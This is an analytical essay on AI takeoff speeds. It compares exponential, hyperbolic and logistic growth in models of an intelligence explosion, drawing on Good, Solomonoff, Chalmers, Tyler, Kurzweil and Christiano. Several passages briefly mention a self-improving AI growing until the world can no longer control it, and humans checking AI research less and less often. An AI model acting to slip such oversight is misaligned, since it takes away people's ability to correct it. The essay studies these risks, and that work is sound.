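# Do Arguments for a Fast AI Takeoff Need Growth That Is Faster Than Exponential?

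## Exponential growth, faster growth and the meanings of takeoff

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) that would begin once machines could design better machines than people can. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Its length matters because governments and laboratories could find and correct mistakes during a takeoff of several decades, but would have almost no chance to do so during one of several days. The usual argument for expecting a short takeoff is that an intelligence explosion will happen.

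People on both sides of this argument disagree about what "explosion" means. Some mean exponential growth, like that of compound interest, seen over a short period. Others mean growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Still others mean the crossing of a threshold, as when a lump of uranium gets large enough to sustain a chain reaction.

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he spoke of an "explosion" of machines designing machines. His better-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), where he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'"

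That passage describes a cause, machines designing better machines, but gives no growth rate, doubling time or deadline. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) laid out the reasoning step by step in *The Singularity*. He argued that a machine more intelligent than people can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, then it can design one more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

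Good's chain of machines designing better machines is compatible with very different growth curves. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the next improvement is 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If every generation instead improves by the full 10% and takes the same time to build, growth is exponential. If each generation also takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Good's argument doesn't imply any of these curves without two more numbers: how much better each machine is than its designer, and how long each design takes.

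Chalmers deliberately leaves this open. People often use "singularity" as a synonym for the intelligence explosion, and he applies the word to Good's mechanism whether or not any quantity goes to infinity. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, found the matter unsettled enough to devote part of *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) to what an intelligence explosion could mean.

### Constant doublings and shrinking doublings

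A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate. Each doubling then takes the same amount of time, called the doubling time. For example, a quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year. It reaches 32 times its original size after ten years and about a thousand times after twenty, but its percentage growth rate stays the same.

Now suppose the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, with each taking half as long as the one before.

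| Size (start = 1) | Years needed if every doubling takes 2 years | Years needed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |

The shrinking doublings all fit inside four years, however many there are, and the calculated size is infinite at the four-year mark. That date is called a finite-time singularity, and growth that approaches one in this way is called hyperbolic, after the shape of its curve. The size multiplied by the time left stays constant, so the size is 1 with four years to go, 2 with two years to go and 4 with one year to go.

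Hyperbolic growth is one kind of faster-than-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. Not every kind reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose each doubling takes 2 years divided by its number in the sequence, so the first takes 2 years, the second 1 year, the third two-thirds of a year and the fourth half a year. The growth rate rises forever, but the sum of the doubling times has no upper limit, so the size is finite on every date.

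Real quantities tend to reach limits as they grow. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out nearly exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling, and levels off there. In the textbook version, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so a population at half its ceiling grows at half its original percentage rate. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate has fallen by only 1%, and nobody could tell the curve from a true exponential using ordinary noisy data.

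On a logarithmic chart, where equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiplications, exponential growth is a straight line and faster-than-exponential growth bends upward. A logistic curve starts straight and then flattens.

The idea that AI might shorten its own doubling times goes back at least to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years through the work of several thousand creative scientists and engineers. He then supposed that artificial researchers joined them. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the community is twice as large, and he assumes costs halve in two years instead of four. Cheaper computing makes it possible to add more artificial researchers, who bring costs down faster still.

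Solomonoff wrote this loop as a pair of differential equations, and their solution reaches infinity at a date that depends on spending. His unit of spending was a budget that could, at constant prices, buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community in one year. With that budget, the solution reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of it, the wait is about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred lengthens the wait by a factor of less than five, because growth in this model comes mostly from the feedback.

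Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that when infinities like this one turn up in science, they usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He also knew that his assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper was likely to fail. It had held only because engineers kept inventing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and for technologies that could not be foreseen in 1985 he could offer only "a faith based on performance of the past". Even so, he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years of his middle case, a forecast that doesn't depend on reaching the infinite point.

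The neater series of two years, one year and six months comes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes as a succinct version of Solomonoff's argument. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. If the designers are programs, the first doubling lets them do two years of work in one calendar year, and the next lets them do it in six months. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, because machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. He also combines the two explosions. If each generation is twice as fast as the last and only 10% more intelligent, an infinite number of generations still fits inside four years. The percentage gain in intelligence is the same in every generation, but the curve is hyperbolic because each generation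 takes less calendar time.

The economist Robin Hanson objected at once on a mailing list in November 1996. His first point was that computer power does not equal smartness. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the series as an illustration of positive feedback and said that it "does not describe a plausible situation", partly because nothing justified continuing the fixed doubling time for ever. He still expected explosive progress, from sources that the series left out. Chalmers adds the objection that no such process can go on indefinitely with finite energy. He replies that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so machines could still far surpass people even if the curve failed before the date at which it reaches infinity.

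People who take hyperbolic models of AI seriously therefore need not expect intelligence to become infinite on a particular date. Their forecast concerns the period before the model fails, and its significance depends on how many doublings occur in that period.

### Four questions inside "fast takeoff"

People use the terms "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" inconsistently. Matthew Barnett complained that when he asked people arguing for one or the other to be specific, they turned out to mean something quite different from what he had assumed. His *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collected about a dozen definitions. Much of the variety comes from conflating four questions: how much calendar time passes, whether there is a jump, whether the growth rate keeps rising, and whether the growth happens in one project or across the whole economy.

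The simplest measure of takeoff speed is calendar time, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide readership. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the researcher Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The period begins when a machine is roughly as capable as a human and ends when it reaches what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He cared about the length of this period because institutions need time to react.

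These bands don't specify the shape of the curve. An AI system whose ability doubled every day could take off fast in Bostrom's sense while growing only exponentially. A hyperbolic process whose first doubling took fifty years, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before, would take a century to reach infinity, and its growth would feel slow for most of that time.

Grace's test for a discontinuity, or jump, which Barnett quotes, is whether an advance pushes some measure of progress well above what people would have predicted by extending the past trend. She expresses its size in years of past progress. Barnett, by contrast, defines a continuous takeoff as one that stays roughly in line with the extrapolation. He admits that it is difficult to choose which trend to extend. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a forecaster who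 extended the eighteenth-century trend would have failed to predict the industrial revolution.

AI progress could also be dangerously fast without a sudden jump. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous. Davidson forecast about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

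Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by the growth rate of world output in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Alexander reproduces the definition in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise any economy that doubled in a year would count as a slow takeoff, because that year would fall within a four-year period in which output also doubled.

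An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore involves accelerating growth, because the world economy would pass through growth rates it has never reached before on the way to still higher ones. He gave fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. Barnett notes a further possibility, which he calls "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

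The term "slow takeoff" has caused a good deal of confusion. In *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong objects that people use "slow" for scenarios that may arrive sooner than the "fast" ones, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, writes in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that both the "fast" and "slow" camps expect a faster-than-exponential loop of AI improving AI. The "fast" camp thinks automating AI research is enough to start the loop, which then produces vastly superhuman AI within months. The "slow" camp thinks the loop also needs robots and factories to automate the physical side of making AI, so it takes years.

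Accounts of takeoff also differ in what they expect to grow and how they measure it. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself until the world could no longer control it. Hanson thought it unlikely that one project, or even a handful, could get so far ahead of everyone else, so people class his view as "slow". Yet he has also argued that machine intelligence could make the whole economy double in a matter of months, which is fast in calendar time. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), separates a takeoff in what AI systems can do from a takeoff in their effect on the world, since the two may happen at different times. In Cotra's version of the fast view, AI systems improve rapidly for months while physical technology barely improves, and then decades or centuries of invention arrive almost at once.

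Once these meanings are separated, the dispute about explosive growth involves two questions. The first is whether "explosion" means a steep stretch of exponential growth, growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, or the crossing of a threshold. The second is whether the choice of meaning makes any reason for expecting a fast takeoff stronger or weaker.

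## The view that an explosion is exponential growth seen over a short window

Tim Tyler, who writes about evolution and machine intelligence, argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that the explosion people are waiting for began millions of years ago and is still under way. By "explosion" he means exponential growth from a chain reaction, as in a nuclear bomb, so he counts any exponential increase in intelligence that feeds on itself as an intelligence explosion.

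His argument depends on what counts as the self-improving system. Good's explosion starts with a machine that can outthink any person, and no such machine was in sight when Tyler wrote. Tyler requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own workings, and people and their machines, taken together, already meet that requirement. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or build one without sophisticated machinery, so each generation of machines helps to produce the next. Programs also translate high-level instructions into machine code, reorganise existing code and find errors, all of which programmers once did by hand.

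Tyler argues that networks of people and machines design the machines, and that both the machines and the connections are improving. He therefore calls it a fallacy to object that people design the machines and individual people are not getting any cleverer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical analysis from the research group Forethought, similarly defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work. But that definition also includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out, so a self-improving system need not grow exponentially.

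Tyler expects no sudden speed-up when people leave the process, because machines overtake people in one field at a time and programs will already be writing most of the code by then. He imagines people reviewing the programs' work less and less often as they come to trust it.

That is a good argument against a sudden jump, but it doesn't support a constant growth rate. Suppose programs make ten rounds of improvement in a day, and people then take nine days to check the result. A hundred rounds then take 100 days. If people check only after every hundred rounds, those rounds take 19 days, and with no checks they take ten. If each round brings the same percentage improvement, the growth rate has risen tenfold by the time the checks are gone. People could withdraw too gradually for anyone to notice a break, and growth would still be faster than exponential while they withdrew.

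Tyler's own evidence also supports this. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest animal nervous systems doubled in size about every 15 million years and that robot controllers double in processing power every year or two. Brain size and processing power are different quantities, so joining the two series doesn't prove that either one accelerated. But if they are stages of a single explosion, as Tyler believes, its doubling time has shrunk by a factor of about ten million. He also writes that tool use and the internet "accelerated" the explosion. He makes a strong case that there is no break between past and future, but a much weaker one that the growth is strictly exponential.

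### The argument over when an explosion starts

In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, Muehlhauser invited comments on a paper he had written with Anna Salamon. Tyler replied that it was painful to see them use "intelligence explosion" only for future developments. He wrote that a nuclear explosion begins when critical mass is reached, and that nobody should date it from when the bomb casing shatters just because that is when people start to get hurt. He thought the wrong starting date had led people to expect a future "ignition point" that would never come. He also thought it led them to overlook thousands of years of history from which they could learn how the process works.

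Tyler had seen only one defence of the future-only usage, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) by the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, and he found it feeble. They date the explosion from when a sufficiently able artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". Until then the speed of human thought limits progress, and there is "just growth as usual". Loosemore and Goertzel grant that one could also meaningfully speak of a much longer explosion, but they consider the coming phase different enough to deserve its own name. They don't require any particular growth curve, and would call even a century-long climb to a thousand times human intelligence an explosion of sorts. So they disagree with Tyler about the starting date, but like him they identify the explosion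 mainly by its cause.

In the comments on the draft, one reader objected that it isn't an intelligence explosion if people are still in the loop. Tyler answered that there are many loops, and that automation has already removed people from some of them. Occasional human reviews, he said, would only leave the explosion "slightly muffled". He added that intelligence on Earth is already exploding, "in the sense of undergoing exponential growth". Another commenter thought that most people mean "something more specific than just exponential growth". Tyler partly agreed, saying that explosions "do also have to wind up going rapidly to qualify as such."

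How much this concedes depends on what "rapidly" means. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten uses the example of a savings account. At 1% interest a year, the balance doubles about every 70 years. An account that starts with £1,000 earns £10 in its first year. After 1,400 years and 20 doublings, it holds about £1 billion and earns about £10 million a year. The account is then growing rapidly in pounds per year, but its growth rate is still 1%.

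If Tyler means growth that is rapid in absolute amounts, he has conceded nothing, because every exponential eventually grows that fast. But then a savings account earning 1% interest is also an explosion, and the word no longer identifies anything that should worry or excite anyone. If he means rapid in percentage terms, growth at a constant rate is either rapid from the start or never rapid. A process with a doubling time of 15 million years would not qualify, and it could qualify later only if its doubling time shortened.

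Tyler could also mean rapid compared with the time people need to respond, which seems to me the most sensible reading. Growth with a fixed doubling time of one month would then count as an explosion without ever exceeding an exponential, but growth that has been going on since the first animals would not. So an explosion can still be exponential if its doubling time is short, but Tyler has to give up either the claim that the explosion began with the first animals or the claim that its growth rate is constant.

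### Why an exponential curve has no knee

The "knee" that people often describe in exponential growth, where a slow start gives way to a steep rise, depends on how they draw the chart. It therefore can't give the exponential view a starting date for an explosion, with everything earlier counted as preparation.

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles repeatedly, so that after n doublings its size is 2ⁿ. Moving s doublings further along the curve multiplies the height by a fixed number:

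2ⁿ⁺ˢ = 2ˢ × 2ⁿ

Shifting the curve in time is therefore the same as changing its vertical scale. Any ten doublings of the curve look the same when stretched to fill the page, so no point has a distinctive shape that would make it the knee.

The table shows where one such curve reaches various heights on two ordinary charts. One chart covers the curve's first 10 doublings and the other covers its first 100. Each chart is just tall enough to include the last point.

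| Height on the chart | Chart of 10 doublings | Chart of 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the way up | after 3.4 doublings | after 93.4 doublings |
| 10% of the way up | after 6.7 doublings | after 96.7 doublings |
| Halfway up | after 9 doublings | after 99 doublings |
| Top | after 10 doublings | after 100 doublings |

On the short chart, the curve rises visibly off the axis after three or four doublings and seems to take off around the eighth or ninth. On the long chart, the first ten doublings are invisible. If that chart were 20 centimetres tall, the curve after ten doublings would be far less than the width of an atomic nucleus above the axis, and it would seem to take off only after about 95. Both curves leave the bottom 1% of the chart about 6.6 doublings before the end. Those doublings fill two-thirds of the short chart's width, so the curve bends gently, but only about a fifteenth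 of the long chart's width, so the bend there is close to a right angle.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that on an ordinary chart, the near-vertical part of an exponential appears wherever the chart stops. Someone who takes that part for a singularity will therefore find one nearby on every date. Kelly reproduced charts by Philip Winston that show this. In the first, the curve turns vertical in 30 years' time. When Winston extends it by ten years, the part that had looked vertical now appears closer to horizontal, and a new vertical stretch forms at the new edge.

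Kelly's argument works for exponentials, but he also applied it to a chart that does not show exponential growth. The chart, by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the singularity, covers major events in the history of life and technology. It plots the gap between one event and the next against how long ago they happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points fall roughly on a straight line. Kelly took this for exponential growth, and wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, he would have found the singularity due in 1800.

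An exponential gives a straight line only when the time axis has an ordinary scale. With both scales logarithmic, a line like Kurzweil's means that the gaps shrink in proportion to the time left before a particular date, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Suppose the gap is always a tenth of the time left before the year 2000. As Franklin's chart approached 1800, its gaps would have levelled off at about 20 years, and he would have seen no singularity due that year. To get a straight line running down to his own time, he would have needed a different list of events, crowded with things that seemed important in 1800. (The same bias towards recent events may well explain Kurzweil's line.)

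In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) objected that nobody should extend a line on a chart of that kind. He accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but maintained that it is "nonetheless explosive once the curve reaches transformative levels". He gave the example of the internet, whose forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three yearly doublings while only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and affected the world far more.

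I think Kurzweil and Kelly are both right about this. The two sets of doublings are identical as growth, but they differ in how the size of the network compares with the number of people in the world who might use it. An exponential has no special point of its own, but it can cross an important level on a definite date, and if its doubling time is short, it goes quickly from well below that level to well above it. For AI, the obvious level is human ability. Anyone who uses "explosion" in Kurzweil's sense needs to say which level they mean.

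A ceiling on growth can give the curve a knee. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, suggests in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the "knee" could be approximated as the moment when an S-curve begins to depart from the corresponding exponential. This knee is a real feature of the curve, but growth begins to run out there, with only about a tenfold increase left, so it can't be used to find the start of an explosion.

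The best-known recent statement of the exponential view comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the takeoff had already started and described exponential progress this way: it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards ..." In July 2026 he went further, saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts this gradual transformation with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version. The contrast is overdrawn, since Kurzweil agrees in his reply to Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event.

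Smoothness doesn't show that growth is exponential, though, because a hyperbolic curve is just as smooth until the date when it reaches infinity. Altman also writes that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, and that the rate of technological progress will keep accelerating. If research ten times as fast cut doubling times in proportion, a doubling that now takes two years would take about ten weeks, whereas in exponential growth the doubling time stays constant.

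Felten distinguishes more sharply between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. He points out that exponential growth is very common in nature and society, and that computing is special because its doubling time is so short. Doubling every 18 months for about fifty years gives 33 doublings, a nearly ten-billion-fold increase. A literal singularity would need machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential, and Felten says he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting that. He adds that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows that way over time.

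The first of these claims leaves out Solomonoff's equations, which supply a theoretical basis, though their assumptions are open to doubt. Paul Christiano challenged the second in a comment under the post. He wrote that population once grew at 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1%, and then 1%. A population takes about 69,000 years to double at the first of those rates and about 70 years at the last. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but asked whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity even if nothing became infinite.

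### How scientists use the word "explosion"

Tyler described his definition as slightly technical, so it is worth looking at what technical usage is. It differs from one field to another.

In probability theory, exponential growth is not an explosion. The simplest case is a birth process, a count that goes up by one at random moments. When the count is k, births arrive at an average rate F(k), so the average wait for the next one is 1/F(k). The process explodes if infinitely many births happen in a finite time. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (Gottfried and Großkinsky, 2024) starts from the classical theorem that this happens exactly when all the average waits add up to a finite number.

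Suppose a population starts with one individual and each member produces one offspring a year on average, so that F(k) = k. The average waits between births are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum has no limit. The population grows exponentially, taking on average about 14.4 years to reach a million and 28.2 to reach a trillion, and it never becomes infinite. If births instead arrive at a rate of k² a year, the average waits are 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64 years. Once this population reaches a million, it takes on average another half a minute to become infinite.

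The definition is the same for more general populations, whose members have offspring at various random ages. Alsmeyer, Kolesko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explosion of Crump-Mode-Jagers processes with critical immediate offspring* that many applications assume the expected population grows exponentially, which guarantees that the population stays finite at all times. A probability theorist can therefore show that a population does not explode by showing that its expected size grows exponentially. Growth that is faster than every exponential but never reaches infinity, such as births at a rate of k times the logarithm of k, doesn't count as an explosion either.

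Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, use a much looser standard. One of their basic models makes each value of a series equal to the previous value times a constant ρ, plus a random shock. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the effect of a shock fades. When ρ is 1, the effect persists at its original size. When ρ is above 1, the effect grows, and econometricians call the series explosive. With ρ = 1.02, the effect grows by 2% each period and doubles in about 35 periods, which is exponential growth, and not very fast. Economists look for this pattern in share and house prices as a sign of a bubble. The term "explosive" distinguishes such a series from a stable one, which settles down after a disturbance, and doesn't require growth faster than exponential.

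Chemists use the word "explosion" for both exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. When hydrogen burns in oxygen, a free hydrogen atom can set off a short sequence of reactions that uses it up and releases three more. Other reactions, and collisions with the walls of the vessel, remove free atoms. If this branching outpaces removal, the number of free atoms grows exponentially for as long as the temperature stays about the same and the fuel lasts. Chemists call this a chain-branching explosion, and it fits Tyler's definition.

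In a thermal explosion, the reaction heats the mixture, which makes it react faster and release heat faster. In a standard simplified model that ignores heat loss and fuel consumption, the reaction rate rises exponentially with temperature, and the temperature goes to infinity in a finite time. In a real vessel, the fuel runs out first. Many real explosions involve both branching and heating, since a branching reaction usually gives off heat, and an observer can't tell from the bang alone which kind of growth led up to it.

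So Tyler's use of "explosion" is legitimate, and nobody can refute him by insisting that explosions are hyperbolic. But he can't appeal to usage to correct people who use the word differently. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in capabilities that might follow if AI progress accelerates once AI systems can design and build better ones. A reader who replies that such an explosion has been going on since the first animals is using the term in a different sense.

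Kelly seems to have reached a similar conclusion about "singularity". In early 2026, a reader of his essay objected that the singularity had always been about whether new forms of coordination would emerge and reorganise everything beneath them, not about rates of growth. In what appears to be his reply, Kelly admitted conflating the singularity with an intelligence explosion, and agreed that an abrupt transition could come "any day now".

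Knowing what people mean by "explosion" can prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't establish how long the next doubling of AI capability will take. Even if Tyler is right that people and machines already form a self-improving system, we would need measurements of its growth, or a good account of what drives it, to know whether its doubling time is constant.

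## The view that an explosion is growth faster than any exponential

People who expect growth faster than any exponential usually start from what drives AI progress and work out whether its doubling time should shrink. Not all of them define an explosion by a particular growth curve. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A jump from one constant growth rate to a much higher one would count as an explosion under this definition.

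*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is much stricter, reserving the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without more human labour or computing power from outside. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, includes accelerated growth in his definition of it. Such growth could be exponential or faster, because the yearly gains of an exponential also increase.

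Many of the best-known scenarios are nevertheless based on hyperbolic growth. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) trace the idea from Solomonoff through Good, Chalmers and Bostrom to recent forecasts. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and expect friction to turn any such growth into an S-curve that levels off far below infinity.

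### One equation and three kinds of growth

Most of the recent debate uses a single equation. Let A be some measure of AI capability or efficiency. Its speed of improvement is

dA/dt = k × A^p

where ^ means "to the power of". The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth power p determines how much faster improvement becomes as A grows. If p is 0, a better AI system improves no faster than a worse one. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

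Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = k × A^(p − 1)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p − 1), and the next doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last. When p is 1, that factor is 1, so the doubling time is constant and A grows exponentially, as e^(kt). For any other p, the solution starting from A = 1 is

A = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p))

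When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. A grows linearly if p is 0, as the square of time if p is 0.5, and as the tenth power of time if p is 0.9. All of these eventually fall behind every exponential. When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/((p − 1)k), and A goes to infinity.

The table gives the results when the first doubling takes two years.

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to grow 1,024-fold | Years to reach infinity |
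|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | 2,046 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 150 | never |
| 1 | the same | 20 | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 14.9 | 29.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 2 | half | 4.0 | 4 |

The bottom row shows Yudkowsky's series of two years, one year and six months. The row for p = 1.1 also shows hyperbolic growth, but its first thousandfold increase takes 15 years, compared with 20 for an exponential. Someone living through those 15 years would notice the difference but would hardly call it a different kind of event.

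Economists call exponential growth a "knife edge" in this model because it requires p to be exactly 1. Any other value produces either growth that keeps slowing in percentage terms or growth that heads for infinity. This reverses Felten's objection, because exponential growth now looks like the unusual case that needs explaining.

But the knife-edge argument works only if nothing pushes p towards 1, and in many familiar cases something does. A thousand rabbits breed about a thousand times as fast as one rabbit, and every pound in a savings account earns the same interest. In both cases, p is 1 because each unit behaves like all the others. To see whether anything similar holds for AI research, we need a model of research.

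### Deriving p from a model of research

The usual starting point is a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, with A as the efficiency of AI software and L as the amount of research labour, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The number λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures the gains from adding researchers who work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce raises its output by only about 52%, because people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The number β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find. If β is 0.4 and the workforce stays the same, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about 24% each time efficiency doubles.

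As long as people do the research, L doesn't depend on A. The growth power is then 1 − β, which is below 1, so a fixed workforce makes slower and slower percentage progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists find this in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Jones explained the steady exponential growth of technology by the exponential growth of the population that works on it. In his model, efficiency grows at a constant rate if the workforce does, whatever the values of λ and β. So exponential growth in AI efficiency doesn't show that p is 1 if research budgets also grew exponentially.

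Full automation changes the equation. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let C be compute, the computing power they run on. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same computers, so L = C × A. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With compute fixed, this is the power-law model with p = 1 + λ − β. Solomonoff's loop depends on the same substitution, but uses cheaper hardware instead of better software.

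In the example above, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so p is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the artificial workforce, which speeds up research by 52%, but ideas also become harder to find, which cuts that faster pace by 24%. The growth rate rises by about 15%, so the next doubling takes about 87% as long. If λ and β swap values, p is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

Researchers often summarise this balance with r, the returns to research, which equals λ/β in this model. Suppose the research workforce has been growing steadily. Then each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency doubles r times. The two quantities are related by

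p − 1 = λ − β = β × (r − 1)

Since β is positive, p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. But r alone doesn't determine how quickly doubling times shrink. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5 but p is only 1.1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three AI subfields, with substantial uncertainty.

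Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's explosion may fail to happen if ideas get harder to find or something outside the loop holds it back. In the Jones model, if β is greater than λ, machines can keep designing better machines forever while the percentage improvement gets smaller each year.

The step L = C × A is also open to dispute. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that defends taking the hypothesis seriously, one commenter disputed the assumption that the number of "AI researchers" rises in proportion to effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency. The commenter also doubted that artificial researchers would have the same attributes as human ones, including the same β. If research labour rose only as the square root of effective compute, for example, p would be 1 + λ/2 − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, p would fall from 1.2 to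 0.9, and the acceleration would disappear.

The substitution, however, counts only increases in the number of artificial researchers. AI systems could also use research to make their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that yielded more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord therefore describes the model as a labour explosion and something of a lower bound on an intelligence explosion.

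### Christiano's case and a model that assumed exponential growth

Paul Christiano expects roughly hyperbolic progress for some time, and has described two easy ways to get it. One is physical expansion, in which machines build more machines while energy is plentiful. Growth is then proportional to size, which gives p = 1 without any new technology. If a bigger civilisation also develops better technology, p becomes 1 + α. Diminishing returns to technology make α smaller, but it stays above zero. If α is 0.25, each doubling takes about 84% as long as the last.

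That condition is much easier to meet than r above 1. In the derivation from Jones, compute is fixed, so better software alone has to overcome the growing difficulty of research. When the number of machines can grow as well, physical growth alone gives p = 1, and any technological progress raises p above 1. This route takes more calendar time, because the machines have to be built.

Christiano's other route works without physical growth if the returns to technology are good enough on their own, and he thinks modern information technology has had such returns. He also gives weight to the long acceleration of economic growth over history, and thinks further acceleration is the best guess even if the past doesn't fit a hyperbola exactly.

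He roughly estimated that AI efficiency would double about every year with people alone doing the research, and every six months by the time AI did most of the work. After that, he expected a roughly hyperbolic path. He gave no value for p. If p is 1.5, ten doublings, starting with one of six months, would take about 20 months. They would take five years if the doubling time stayed at six months, and ten years if it stayed at one year.

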